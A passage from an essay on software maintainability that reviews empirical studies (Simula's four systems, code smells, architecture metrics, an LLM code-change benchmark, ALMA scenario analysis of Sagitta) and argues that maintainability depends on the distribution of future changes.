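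We can defend a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. If we leave out silly requests, the original parcel function ranks above its scrambled copy, and A ranks above A′. We can't rank A and B without a distribution of change requests, but a vague forecast may be enough. People who disagree about whether 70% or 95% of tax changes will be common can still agree on the shared function.

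### Four systems built from one specification

A direct way to find out how many real pairs of programs are like the scrambled function, and how many are like A and B, would be to have several developers make the same changes to different programs that do the same job. Simula Research Laboratory in Norway did almost this. It had hired four companies to each build a web system for tracking its studies, all from the same specification. After two years of use, Simula replaced the platform the systems ran on. It then hired six professional developers to connect the systems to the new platform, replace the login, and add a new kind of configurable report.

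Each developer did all three tasks on one system and then repeated them on another. Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, compared the effort this took with earlier judgements of the same code. Two experienced engineers had ranked the systems after reading them. Another ranking came from object-oriented metrics such as the number of methods in a class and the number of calls between classes. Yamashita and Counsell added the number of "code smells", patterns that programmers regard as signs of bad design. An example is the "God Class", a single class that does too much of the system's work.

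| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price to build (euros) | 25,370 | 51,860 | 18,020 | 61,070 |
| Lines of code in all languages (Sjøberg and colleagues) | 15,943 | 30,429 | 10,440 | 11,303 |
| Rank by object-oriented metrics (1 = most maintainable) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Rank by first and second expert | 1, 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Rank by number of smells | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
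| Rank by smells per line | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average hours in the first round (Yamashita and Counsell) | 84 | 131 | 59 | 63 |
| Hours adjusted for round (Sjøberg and colleagues) | 24 | 39 | 17 | 28 |

The object-oriented metrics ranked System C last, mainly because of its large, complex classes, but it took the least work. Ranking by smells per line put System B first, but it took the most work. Ranking by total smells gave the same order as the first-round hours, but so did ranking by lines of code, and bigger systems tend to have more smells. With four systems, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of exactly matching the order of the hours.

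Even the measured order of the systems isn't completely certain. Developers needed about twice as long in the first round as in the second, so Yamashita and Counsell used only the first, which left one or two developers per system. They found that System D took less work than System A. Sjøberg and colleagues used both rounds, measured the time developers spent in the files, and found that System A took less. The two first-round developers on System A took 57 and 110 hours, a bigger difference than that between the averages for A and D. In both analyses, System C took the least work to change and System B the most.

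In *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) also applied the Maintainability Index and other structural measures to these systems. The metrics gave inconsistent results, and only larger size and low cohesion (the contents of a class not belonging closely together) were strongly associated with more effort. This gives some support to the view that smaller code is easier to change, whatever the change.

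The experts' comments suggest instead that which system is easiest to change depends on the size of the change. They thought that System C would be easy to maintain as long as the tasks were small, but that nobody could realistically extend it very far. They recommended System D for large extensions, and said that System B's design would have suited a bigger system. The developer who worked on System B complained about a complicated framework with too many layers, which its builders seem to have designed for growth that didn't happen.

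The experiment tested only one side of the rank reversal that the experts predicted. All three tasks were small or medium-sized, so they couldn't show whether System C would lose to System D on a large extension. Arisholm and Sjøberg had warned in *Towards a Framework for Empirical Assessment of Changeability Decay* that results from a set of benchmark changes hold only for those changes. They defined changeability as declining "with respect to" a given change when that change takes more effort in a later version of a program than in an earlier one.

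The study of code smells went down to the level of individual files. A plug-in recorded how long each developer spent on each one, and the developers modified 298 of the 379 Java files. Sjøberg and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in effort each factor accounts for:

| Factors in the model, besides developer, system and round | Share of variation in effort explained (adjusted R²) |
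|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 12 kinds of smell | 0.36 |
| File size | 0.38 |
| Smells and file size | 0.42 |
| Smells, file size and number of revisions | 0.58 |
| File size and number of revisions | 0.58 |

File size alone did slightly better than all 12 smells together. After Sjøberg and colleagues adjusted for size and revisions, no smell was significantly linked to more effort. One smell, "Refused Bequest", in which a class doesn't use what it inherits from another, was linked to less effort.

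Holding the number of revisions constant is questionable, because the developers made those revisions while doing the tasks. If a smell causes a developer to need more attempts, adjusting for the attempts hides part of the harm. With an adjustment for size only, one smell, "Feature Envy", was still linked to more effort at the 5% level. A method has this smell when it uses another class's data more than its own. The evidence is weak because 12 smells were tested, and chance alone would produce 0.6 such results on average. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, also found the evidence on smells and measured effort inconsistent once confounding factors were taken into account.

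The same log is relevant to the premise that understanding old code is a large part of the work. Developers spent 60% of the recorded time in existing files that they modified, 6% in files that they only read, and 34% in files that they created, where the quality of the old code probably mattered less. Time in a modified file includes reading it, so the log can't separate understanding from editing. One developer spent 75% of their time on System A in new files, while another spent 25% on the same tasks. The effect of bad old code on maintainers therefore depends partly on how much of it they choose to work with.

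### Architecture metrics and local changes

Low coupling should keep a change within one part of a program. In *Quantifying the Encapsulation of Implemented Software Architectures*, Bouwers, van Deursen and Visser (2014) tested this on ten open-source Java systems with an average history of six years. They treated each top-level package as a component and called a change local if it touched files in only one component. They then examined which of 12 architecture metrics were associated with a high share of local changes.

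A metric's value describes the code on one date and can change as the code does. Bouwers and colleagues therefore calculated each metric monthly and compared it only with changes made during periods when its value was roughly stable. These periods typically lasted two to six months. In a typical period, about 85% of the changes were local.

Only three metrics had a significant correlation of at least moderate strength with the share of local changes. The strongest, with a rank correlation of 0.47, was the share of "internal" code, which is code in files with no dependencies to or from other components. The correlation was −0.30 for the share of code that other components depend on and −0.31 for the share that depends on other components. The number of dependencies between components was not among the three, perhaps because a single dependency can involve one file or a hundred.

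This is probably the best result for a static metric in these studies, and it makes sense because changing code that nothing else uses is unlikely to require changes to other components. A correlation of 0.47 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The outcome measured was locality, not hours, and a local change can be very hard. Each system was also judged only on the requests it received. An architecture that kept 85% of these within one component might do much worse if its users started asking for something that affects every component, such as support for several languages.

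### Checking design properties directly

A newer approach checks for particular design decisions instead of using general metrics. For *Needle in the Repo* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a request for a change or a series of changes. A language model carries out the request. Hidden tests then check what the code does, and a hidden script checks its structure. The model passes only if the code passes both.

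In one project, the model has to make a function `add` work for `int`, then also for `float` and `double`, and then also for `long long`. It can write a separate copy of the function for each type, or it can write a template, a single definition from which the compiler generates a version for each type. Both solutions pass the tests, but the script accepts only solutions with a general definition and at most one type-specific version.

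The script is based on the assumption that more types will be added, such as the paper's examples of `unsigned int` and `float128`. If they are, the template needs no new code, while the copies need another function for each one. If the next request is for `int` addition to report an overflow, both designs need one new or edited function, because C++ allows a special version next to a template. So the template comes close to dominating the copies, and the check seems reasonable. But the check would also reject a template with special versions for both `int` and `float`, which might be the right design if those types need their own rules.

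The forecast matters more in another project, where users can already filter records through a structured form and the model has to let them type `status=open, priority=3` instead. The script checks for signs that the model wrote a second parser, such as its own code for converting text to numbers, instead of passing the input to the existing validation code. None of the models passed this check. As with the tax rule, sharing the validation code is better if the rules for typed and structured filters will mostly change together, and worse if typed filters will soon need several rules of their own.

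Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a model with or without a coding agent's tools. On average, the configurations passed 36.2% of the 21 cases. The best two, agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed 12. Newer models have since overtaken both. The pass rate was 53.5% for projects with a single change and 20.6% for those with a series of changes. In 64 of 483 results, or 13.3%, the code passed the tests but failed the structural check. The count of 64 is uncertain because the counts for individual projects in the paper's table add up to only 32.

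These checks can find problems that general metrics miss, such as a second parser that duplicates the first, because someone who knew the project decided in advance which structure would make later changes easier. Zhu and colleagues accordingly present the suite as a diagnostic tool for specific problems, not as a universal measure of maintainability. They did not have anyone make further changes to the finished code, so it remains a prediction that the solutions that passed would have been easier to change.

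## Why the distribution of changes is not settled when code is written

When Zhu and colleagues checked for a template, they assumed that somebody would later ask for more number types. They had to guess this, just as a programmer choosing between programs A and B has to guess p, the share of requests that will add a shape. There are three possible reasons why nobody can look up the distribution of future changes. It may exist without the programmer knowing it. There may be no single distribution, because a program has only one history and any probability has to come from similar programs. Or the distribution may depend on which program the programmer writes.

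Which of these is right affects the claim that program A is more maintainable than program B. If programmers just don't know the distribution, the claim is already true or false when they write the code, and better information would show which. If the probability depends on which other programs someone compares, the claim is incomplete until they name those programs. If users' requests depend on the design, choosing A also changes the requests that A will receive.

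### Ignorance of an existing distribution

Some future changes are already certain when a programmer starts work. Parliament may have passed a tax rate that takes effect in January, or the sales department may have promised a customer support for a second currency. A programmer who doesn't know about these changes can find out by asking.

Other changes are predictable only in bulk. Suppose an agency has built 400 web shops, and 240 of their owners asked for a second currency within five years. The agency can expect about 60 of its next 100 customers to ask too, but it can't tell which ones. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called this kind of probability statistical, because it comes from records. People can work out the other measurable kind, a priori probability, without records, as with a fair die. With enough cases, a business can treat either kind of risk as a fixed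 cost.

Knight also described an urn of red and black balls. Someone who counts the balls knows the chance of drawing a red one. Someone who is only allowed to look inside has to estimate it, because they lack a fact about the urn. If programmers lacked only this sort of fact about p, their estimates would converge as records grew longer, and they would eventually agree on whether p is above the break-even point of 4/7.

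A single program accumulates such records slowly. Arisholm and Sjøberg logged changes to Genova, a software design tool with about ten developers, and had recorded 34 when they wrote their paper. Suppose a drawing program has a log of the same length, in which 17 of the 34 requests added a shape. The usual 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so p could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, a range that includes the break-even point.

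Estimating the distribution from a log of past requests assumes that later requests will resemble earlier ones. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Software Evolution*, Xie, Chen and Neamtiu analysed 653 releases of seven open-source programs. They separated changes to a function's interface, which is what other code must know to call it, from changes to its body. In six of the seven programs, interface changes made up a larger share of the total early in the program's life than later. By the time a team has a log long enough for a good estimate, the distribution may have changed.

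### One history and many reference classes

Arisholm and Sjøberg pointed out that nobody can directly measure trends in how hard a real system is to change, because developers implement a given change only once, which leaves no baseline for the effort it took. To provide a baseline, they proposed an experiment that would time developers on a small practice change and split them into two groups of equal skill. One group would then make a set of changes to the old version of a system, while the other made the same changes to the new version.

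Researchers can't measure the probability of a change request by experiment. A shop's owner either asks for a second currency in the next five years or doesn't, and researchers can't rerun those years to see how often the request comes up. They can only count requests in other programs, or in other years of the same program, and must decide which of these are similar enough to compare.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases used to estimate a probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. Nobody else is identical to Alice, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and the death rate depends on which people it includes.

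Now suppose that the drawing program is for schools. In the records of earlier drawing programs, 75% of requests added a new kind of object and the rest added an operation. In the records of earlier school programs, only 40% added a new kind of object. At 75%, program A needs edits in fewer places on average, but at 40% program B does, with 2.2 places per change against program A's 3.4. Both sets of records are accurate, but the ranking depends on which set the team uses. The team could use only the records of drawing programs for schools, but there might be just two such programs, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

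Similar programs can grow very differently. Samba and vsftpd, both in Xie and colleagues' sample, are open-source file servers written in C. Samba grew from 5,514 lines of code to more than a million in 15 years, while vsftpd grew from 6,774 to 15,711 in eight. A developer starting a new file server could reasonably take either as a guide to how it will grow.

The changes were also more concentrated in some programs than in others. In SQLite, a database, 20% of the functions received about two thirds of all changes to functions, but in Quagga, which runs network routers, that share was spread over 40% of the functions. Where programmers edit code depends partly on how they divided it up, so these figures are only an indirect record of what users wanted.

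Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of this problem also affect the main definitions of probability besides frequency, at least those informative enough to guide decisions. He proposed treating probability as conditional from the start. A currency request can then have a definite chance given that the program is a web shop, even if it has no unconditional chance. For maintainability, this means that a reference distribution has to come with its reference class, as in "easy to change, for a school program". Hájek accepted that people would still have to find out which class to rely on.

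Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models forecast currency requests for thousands of web shops and fit the past data about equally well, but for one large group of shops, one model predicts a 70% chance of a request and the other 30%. The analysts check what share of these shops made the request. Whatever the share, at least one model must be off by 20 points or more. If it was 40%, for example, the first model is 30 points too high, and the analysts can correct it. They repeat this until the models rarely disagree.

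For example, to bring the two models within 5 points of each other in 95% of cases, Roth and Tolbert's formulas, which leave out constant factors, give 800 rounds of correction and about 34,000 records. A company that hosts 100,000 shops could collect that many. But the records have to come from the same distribution as the shops it wants to predict, and the analysts can count only the types of request they have thought to define. Roth and Tolbert also say that the method doesn't solve the problem for an individual case, and a team deciding how to write one program is dealing with an individual case.

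Knight thought that many business decisions were harder still. When a manufacturer considers enlarging a factory, the situation is so unusual that there is "no valid basis of any kind" for grouping it with others. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. Knight added that this uncertainty is a matter of degree, because nothing is completely unique and people can always group cases if they accept looser similarities. Changes in tax rates are close to the insurable end, far from the requests that will follow the launch of a new kind of product, which are close to the other end.

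Milton Friedman rejected the distinction. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, an economics site, he wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. We could get a value of p from a programmer by offering bets. A programmer who bets as if p were 0.7 should choose program A, and a colleague who bets as if it were 0.5 should choose B. These values help each of them decide. But if no records can show who is right, the values describe only the programmers' beliefs and don't make either program more maintainable.

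### Requests that depend on the program

A bug is the simplest case in which the distribution of changes depends on the code. If one invoicing program rounds the tax wrongly and another doesn't, only users of the first will ask for a fix, so the two programs have different change distributions.

A design can also affect requests for new features, because owners often turn down expensive requests and users may learn not to make them. In a blog post on technical debt, Schwab (2024) remarks that code written today "determines the nature and urgency of future changes".

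This has an odd effect on the comparison between A and B. Suppose users of program A notice that new shapes arrive quickly and new operations slowly, and end up asking for shapes 90% of the time. Users of program B notice the opposite and ask for shapes 10% of the time. These are the average numbers of places that a change touches:

| Share of requests that add a shape | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
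| 90% (what users of A ask for) | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 10% (what users of B ask for) | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Each team can check its own records and correctly conclude that it chose the right design for its own users. If each team had started with the other program, it could have become just as satisfied with that one.

The influence can also run the other way. Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, pointed out that developers always leave some functions out for lack of time, money or understanding. The missing functions irritate users in daily use, and users then demand them. If program A's users lack operations because these are slow to arrive, they may ask mostly for operations, while users of B ask mostly for shapes. In that case, the average change touches 4.6 places in A and 3.7 in B, and both teams would have been better off with the other design. Which effect is stronger may vary by product.

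Lehman argued more generally that software changes the needs it serves. His *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) classifies programs by their relation to the environment they run in. S-type programs, such as a routine that sorts a list of numbers, only have to meet an exact specification. Their change distribution is nearly settled from the start because the specification doesn't change. E-type programs do a job in the real world, and Lehman's law of continuing change applies to them.

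*On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) quotes Lehman as saying, "The moment you install that program, the environment changes." Suppose a clinic replaces its paper diary with a booking program. Once patients get used to booking online, they start to expect text message reminders, which nobody expected from the paper diary, so the staff ask the developers to add them.

Godfrey and German describe how people came to use virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer in software, well beyond their original purpose. The developers wanted to let people run programs for several operating systems on one machine. People now also use virtual machines to study malware and to repeat scientific experiments that need an unusual software setup. It would have been hard to predict what malware researchers would request before they had a product to try.

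In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, making one kind of change easier may have led developers to make more changes of that kind. The kernel's developers simplified the interfaces between the kernel and its device drivers, the pieces of code that operate particular hardware. This made new drivers much easier to write, and by 2013 drivers were more than 60% of the kernel's source code. But the growing variety of hardware would have created demand for drivers under any design. That demand may also have been why the developers simplified the interfaces, so we can't infer from the 60% how much the design contributed.

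The statistical evidence for Lehman's laws doesn't settle this either. Xie and colleagues found continuing change in all seven programs they studied, but they had deliberately selected actively maintained programs, so this result was almost inevitable. They could not confirm four of Lehman's eight laws. They also counted changes without recording what prompted them, and many changes have causes outside the program. For example, a shop's software has to follow a new tax law however its programmers designed it. The design therefore only partly determines the distribution of changes, and its influence probably differs a lot between a payroll system and a new kind of consumer product.

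A program's own records can be misleading because users stop requesting changes that take too long. Suppose half the requests for a program are for wording changes, which take an hour each, and half are for new reports, which take 100 hours each. The average is 50.5 hours. After a few years, users give up asking for reports, and the average falls to one hour although nobody has improved the code. The obvious correction is to compare programs using the same list of requests, including those users would make if every change were quick. Those requests are hard to count because few people bother to submit them.

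### Identical code in two firms

Two firms, Holm and Berg, sell drawing software to schools. On 1 January, each starts using a copy of program A, and their teams are equally skilled. Both firms expect three new shapes for every new operation, a mix that suits program A. In March, an engineering company unexpectedly offers Berg a contract, and Berg moves into the engineering market. By the end of the year, Holm's users have asked for four new shapes and Berg's for four new operations.

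| | Places edited in program A | Places program B would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Holm (four new shapes) | 4 | 16 |
| Berg (four new operations) | 20 | 4 |

The code was equally maintainable in both firms on 1 January if we judge by the changes that each firm could foresee, because the program, the skill of the maintainers and the expected distribution were the same. If we judge by the changes that actually came, it was more maintainable at Holm, where the average change touched 1 place, than at Berg, where it touched 5.

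Both judgements are useful. An accountant working out what the choice of program A cost Berg needs the actual changes, which took 16 more edits than they would have in program B. A manager judging whether Berg's programmers chose well should use the foreseeable changes, so that the programmers aren't blamed for a contract nobody expected.

Defining maintainability by the changes that actually occur has a serious drawback. A program's maintainability on 1 January would depend on an offer made in March, and nobody could be sure of it until the firm stopped using the program. Similarly, after a lottery draw we can truthfully say that the winning ticket was already a winner when someone bought it, but the shop could not have charged more for it that day.

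If we judge a program by its foreseeable changes, people can use the judgement in time, but it depends on whose foresight counts. Suppose Berg's directors had been negotiating with the engineering company since the autumn without telling the programmers. Program A was then probably a poor choice on 1 January given what the directors knew, though a good one given what the programmers knew. A sensible standard might be what the team could have learned with a reasonable amount of asking, much as courts judge negligence by what a careful person would have known.

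### Whether maintainability is like fragility

A good objection to the idea that unknown changes leave maintainability unsettled is that maintainability is a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile if it would break easily when knocked, even if nobody ever knocks it, and we can call it fragile without knowing which knocks it will receive. By the same reasoning, code is maintainable now if it would be easy to change, whether or not anyone asks for a change.

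For a given maintainer, the work each possible change would take is settled when the code is written. If adding a new operation to program A would require edits in five places, that is true on the first day, even if nobody ever requests the operation. But a list of the work each change would take doesn't include how likely each change is to be requested, which is needed to weight the changes and reach an overall judgment of maintainability.

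Similarly, whether a car's side window is more fragile than its windscreen depends on the kind of blow. The side window can withstand a punch but shatters under a small steel point, which would only chip the windscreen. People rarely argue about how fragile household objects are, because they have the same ordinary conditions in mind, such as a fall from a table or a knock in the sink. When they need more precision, they can agree on a standard test, such as a drop from a fixed height onto a hard floor.

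A standard test also accounts for people treating fragile things more carefully. A delicate vase kept on a high shelf may outlast a cheap tumbler, but we still call the vase more fragile because we imagine both taking the same knock. Similarly, a standard list of changes would let us compare programs A and B on the same requests, whatever their users had learned to ask for.

Software in general has almost no such standard conditions, and neither ISO/IEC 25010 nor the textbook categories of maintenance work provide them. Almost every program that stays in use for long needs a few common changes, such as moving to a new version of the operating system, but these are a small part of maintenance work.

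Programmers in the same trade agree more about which changes to expect. Payroll programmers expect new tax rates every year, and people who build web shops expect new payment methods. Consistent with this, Arisholm and Sjøberg recommended basing test changes on statistics of the changes made to the same system. They thought that creating a set to represent many systems and fields would be harder and take longer.

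If standard conditions exist only within a trade or an organisation, then "maintainable" has a fairly definite meaning there. It can be true on the day the code is finished that one payroll system is more maintainable than another, just as it can be true that a glass is fragile. But there may be no definite answer to whether a payroll system is more maintainable than a video game. A date-handling library used by both payroll firms and game studios might be easy to change for one group's requests and hard to change for the other's. Code can also move from one trade to another without anyone editing it, as it did when Berg started selling to engineers.

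A trade can also agree on its standard changes and be wrong about which changes are coming. An agreed drop test shows which of two glasses is more fragile, but a caterer can't use it to predict how many will break at a wedding. Similarly, an agreed list of changes makes a judgement of maintainability definite, but how useful that judgement is for planning depends on how well people foresee the changes they will get, which researchers have measured.

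## Whether anticipated changes can fix the distribution

A team that doesn't know which changes are coming can ask the people likely to request them. Software architects developed formal methods for this in the 1990s. Architects using these methods collect change scenarios, which are short descriptions of possible future changes, and work out what each one would involve under a proposed design. A list of scenarios with a probability for each can serve as the change distribution if enough of the scenarios come true and few other requests arrive.

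### Scenario analysis

Parnas's list of decisions likely to change was an early set of change scenarios. In *Scenario-Based Analysis of Software Architecture*, Kazman, Abowd and colleagues used case studies to illustrate a more systematic approach, SAAM (Software Architecture Analysis Method). SAAM separates "direct" scenarios, which show how a design meets its current requirements, from "indirect" ones, which explore how well it would suit future uses. A later method, ATAM (Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method), divides future scenarios into growth scenarios, which cover expected changes, and exploratory scenarios, which cover extreme ones.

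ALMA (Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis) grew out of SAAM and uses only scenarios about the future. Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet, in *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*, describe its five steps:

1. Set the goal of the analysis.
2. Describe the architecture, meaning the main components, what each one does and how they depend on each other.
3. Collect change scenarios, mainly by interviewing stakeholders such as the system's owners, developers and users.
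4. Work out with the developers which components each scenario would affect.
5. Interpret the results in light of the goal.

Analysts often go back and forth between the steps. The scenarios are usually one sentence long, with just enough detail to trace the effects of the change.

The goal comes first because it determines which scenarios to collect:

| Goal | Scenarios to collect | Result |
|---|---|---|
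| Predict maintenance cost | Changes that are likely to happen | An estimate of effort over some period |
| Assess risk | Changes that would be hard to carry out | The kinds of change the design handles badly |
| Compare architectures | Changes that the candidates handle differently | The more suitable candidate |

Each ALMA analysis must have a single goal, and the shapes example shows why. In the earlier mix, 80% of requests correct a single formula. An analyst comparing programs A and B would leave these corrections out, since both programs handle them equally well. The remaining requests would rank the programs correctly, but using only those requests to predict costs would give averages roughly double the true ones.

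A list made for assessing risk is even less suitable for predicting costs, since analysts deliberately fill it with difficult changes. The analysts still need probabilities, because in ALMA a change is a risk when its probability times its cost exceeds what the system's owner will accept.

### The cost formula and equal probabilities

To predict maintenance cost, ALMA uses this formula:

average cost = Σ C(change) × p(change) / n

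C is the cost of carrying out a scenario, p is its probability, and n is the number of scenarios. Apart from the division by n, the formula is the expected cost of change, M.

ALMA's formula divides by the number of scenarios, so in the earlier example where M was 4.8 hours, it gives 2.4 hours with one scenario for each of the two kinds of request. Adding a third scenario with a probability of zero leaves M at 4.8 but lowers ALMA's figure to 1.6. A team could therefore lower its predicted effort by listing changes that nobody will request.

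p may mean the chance that a scenario occurs at all during the period, in which case the probabilities need not add up to 1. The sum is then the expected total cost of the listed changes, and dividing it by n gives an average over everything on the list, including changes that never happen. Padding the list still lowers the result. Dividing by n doesn't affect a comparison of two designs on the same list, because n is the same for both.

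The thesis *Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis* adds a best case and a worst case to the predicted effort. This helps an architect judge whether the prediction is acceptable for that system. But all three figures are based on the same list of scenarios, so the range doesn't account for any error in the list.

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, ALMA gives every scenario the same one. The result then depends on how finely the stakeholders divide the changes they expect. Suppose the stakeholders of the drawing program list two scenarios, "add a shape" and "add an operation". Each gets a probability of one half, and program B has the lower average, 2.5 places against 3 for program A. If they instead split the first scenario into "add a polygon" and "add a curved shape", shapes get a total probability of two thirds, and program A has the lower average, 2.33 places against 3 for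 program B, even though the stakeholders expect the same changes as before.

### Grouping similar changes

No list can include every possible change, so each scenario has to represent a class of similar changes. Lassing and colleagues compare this with a standard technique in software testing. A tester of the parcel-pricing function might try one weight above 20 and one below, and assume that all other weights on the same side of 20 behave the same way. The assumption is safe because the code only compares the weight with 20. If the function also had a special price above 50, the tester would need another case.

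Changes belong to the same class if they take about the same work, and this also depends on the code. A scenario such as "the tax rate changes" can cover changes that take different amounts of work. In the shop that taxes goods and delivery, it could mean changing both rates or only one, and which takes more work depends on whether the code has one shared function or two copies. An analyst who knows how the programmers organised the tax rule will see that the scenario has to be split, but one who doesn't will probably leave it whole and give it a single estimate of the work.

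Architects do scenario analysis early, while the design is still easy to change, so much of the code they need to know about doesn't exist yet. Comparing two designs is even harder, because the classes have to be narrow enough for both.

### Thirteen scenarios and 117 requests

Lassing and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to check a list of change scenarios against what happened. In 1999 they analysed the architecture of Sagitta 2000/SD, which processes large companies' import declarations for Dutch Customs and took an estimated 60 person-years or more to develop. They wanted to assess risk, so they asked stakeholders for changes that might be difficult. Leaving aside purely technical matters, this produced 13 scenarios, such as accepting declarations by e-mail or adopting a new European code system.

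Two years later, they collected all 117 change requests logged between September 1999 and February 2001. Of these, 61 reported bugs, where the software didn't do what its specification said. They excluded the bugs because the original analysis had, and compared the other 56 requests with the 13 scenarios. They called a change complex if it affected the system's overall structure, involved systems with other owners, or led to conflicting versions of a component.

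| | Foreseen in 1999 | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 2 | 9 |
| Not complex | 3 | 42 |

The stakeholders had foreseen 5 of the 56 requests, or 9%. Nine of their 13 scenarios did not occur in those 18 months. Giving each scenario equal probability would have put 69% of the weight on those nine and none on the 51 requests they had not foreseen.

Unforeseen changes on this scale can easily change which design is better. Suppose an architect chose a design because it saved ten hours on each of the five foreseen requests, or 50 hours in total. If it took one hour longer than the alternative on each of the other 51 requests, the choice would have been a mistake.

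The 9% is not a reliable general measure of foresight. The stakeholders had been asked for difficult changes, so missing the 42 simple ones was hardly a failure. A fairer score is that they anticipated two of the eleven complex changes. Of the nine they missed, three were versions of the same request, and Lassing and colleagues later decided that several others only added components and weren't the kind of risk an analysis should look for. The log also left out work that the developers had planned in advance, which is the easiest kind to foresee. Some of the nine predicted scenarios may also have come true after February 2001.

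Five of the nine misses came from requirements that nobody had identified at the start. For example, staff had to close by hand each reason Sagitta found to hold a declaration for checking. Some declarations turned out to have thousands of these reasons, so users asked for a way to close a whole group at once. Lassing and colleagues point out that if the stakeholders had known about such needs, the developers would have built them into the first version. In any test of this kind, the change requests are mostly ones that somebody failed to foresee, because a need foreseen early enough usually never becomes a change request.

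Two other missed requests would have taken expert knowledge of customs to predict. One arose because the system miscalculated charges on goods from outside the European Union that reach the Netherlands through another member state. Most of the people interviewed in 1999 were developing the system, not using it, so a broader mix of interviewees might have anticipated these requests. Lassing and colleagues also considered the less hopeful possibility that such requests follow from changes in national and European rules that nobody can reliably predict.

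The unexpected request that took the most work may have been to let several staff members work on one declaration at the same time. The whole system was built on the assumption that only one person would handle each declaration, so the change affected almost every component. The requirements stated this assumption, but the architecture diagrams didn't show it. Nobody had listed it as something that might change, perhaps because everybody took it for granted. Lassing and colleagues recommend challenging the requirements during the interviews. This seems like good advice, although stakeholders can't question every assumption behind a large system.

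### Correct forecasts with the wrong cost

One of the two complex changes that the stakeholders foresaw was to the business process for handling declarations. Sagitta had a separate Workflow Manager, with tables that set out the steps of the process. In 1999 the analysts concluded that changing the process would require editing only these tables. When the request came, dependencies between components forced the developers to alter the system's structure as well. The scenario had been too broad, because it covered both process changes that could be made in the tables alone and ones that couldn't.

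People can predict a change correctly and still be wrong about how much work it will take. Lassing and colleagues mention a study by Lindvall and Sandahl in which experienced developers were almost always right about the components they expected to change, but clearly underestimated how many components would change.

They also asked an experienced Sagitta developer which of the 56 requests had been complex. The developer could judge 52 and called 20 of them complex. ALMA's criteria had picked out only nine of these 20. Many of the other 11 affected a single, very complicated component, and ALMA counts a change to one component as simple. Fixing the part that calculates charges, for instance, required help from a customs expert. The stakeholders had foreseen three of the 20 changes that the developer called complex.

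An architecture diagram can't show that one component will be unusually difficult inside, and the developers may not know this until they have written it. At Sagitta, the early estimates of both probabilities and costs were poor. However, this was one system and one list, and Lassing and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had followed a system over time to test such an analysis.

### Who writes the list

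Different people will also write different lists of scenarios for the same system. Bengtsson and Bosch, two of ALMA's developers, ran an experiment comparing people working alone, groups whose members hadn't prepared, and groups whose members had each prepared alone before meeting. The prepared groups produced the best lists, and the unprepared groups did no better than individuals. The thesis *Design and Evaluation of Software Architecture*, which calls the study a quasi-experiment, adds that individuals' lists could vary a great deal.

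A plausible explanation is that members of an unprepared group follow whoever speaks first, while people who prepare alone bring different ideas to the meeting. Preparing alone first is easy to do. But researchers in experiments like this one typically mark each list against a reference list of scenarios, not against requests that a real system later receives, so a group could score well by thinking of the same changes as everybody else. At Sagitta, a group of developers might all have agreed that one person would always handle each declaration.

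Variation between individuals is a problem when a list serves as the reference distribution, because two architects with different lists may rank the same designs differently. Larger groups should average out some of these differences. *The impact of group size on software architecture evaluation* (2007) notes that groups in practice range from 2 to 20 people, and that there was no earlier evidence on how group size affects the scenarios they develop.

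### Extrapolating from past changes

A team can look at which parts of the program have changed before instead of asking people. Tudor Gîrba and colleagues called one version of this idea "Yesterday's Weather", after the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. For each past version of a program, they checked whether any of the classes that had recently changed most were also among those that changed most soon afterwards. The score is the share of versions with at least one match. A high score suggests a maintainer should start by reading the recently changed classes. But because one match is enough, a program can score well even if most of its frequently changed classes are different each time.

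Other researchers estimate the probability that each part of a program will change, which they call its change proneness. *A Method for Assessing Class Change Proneness*, by Arvanitou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, combines a class's change history with its dependencies on other classes. The history is measured by the percentage of commits (recorded sets of edits) in which the class changed. Dependencies matter because a change to one class can force changes in the classes that use it.

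Suppose a class called `Invoice` has changed in 10% of past commits for reasons unrelated to other classes, and that it uses a class called `Customer`, which has changed in 40%. If `Invoice` uses a quarter of the functions that `Customer` offers, the method estimates the chance of a change spreading from `Customer` to `Invoice` as 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. If the two causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them changes `Invoice` is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

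In a test on five open-source projects, Arvanitou and colleagues found this combination more accurate and reliable than history alone, several measures of coupling, or an earlier version of the method that used the same constants for every class. This can help a team decide which classes to test most carefully or tidy up first. It doesn't provide the distribution needed to compare designs, because the method predicts where changes will happen but doesn't distinguish between kinds of change.

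Where edits happened also depends on the old design. Suppose a drawing program's users ask for nine new shapes and one new operation, and the programmer makes one commit for each request. In program A, every new shape is a new class, so the existing class `Circle` changes only when the operation is added, in 1 commit out of 10. In program B, every new shape needs another branch in the function `area`, which therefore changes in 9 commits out of 10. Someone looking only at the edit history would conclude that `Circle` is stable and `area` is not, although the users asked for the same things in both cases. To estimate p, the team has to read the requests. Even these may reflect the old design, since users often stop asking for changes that take too long.

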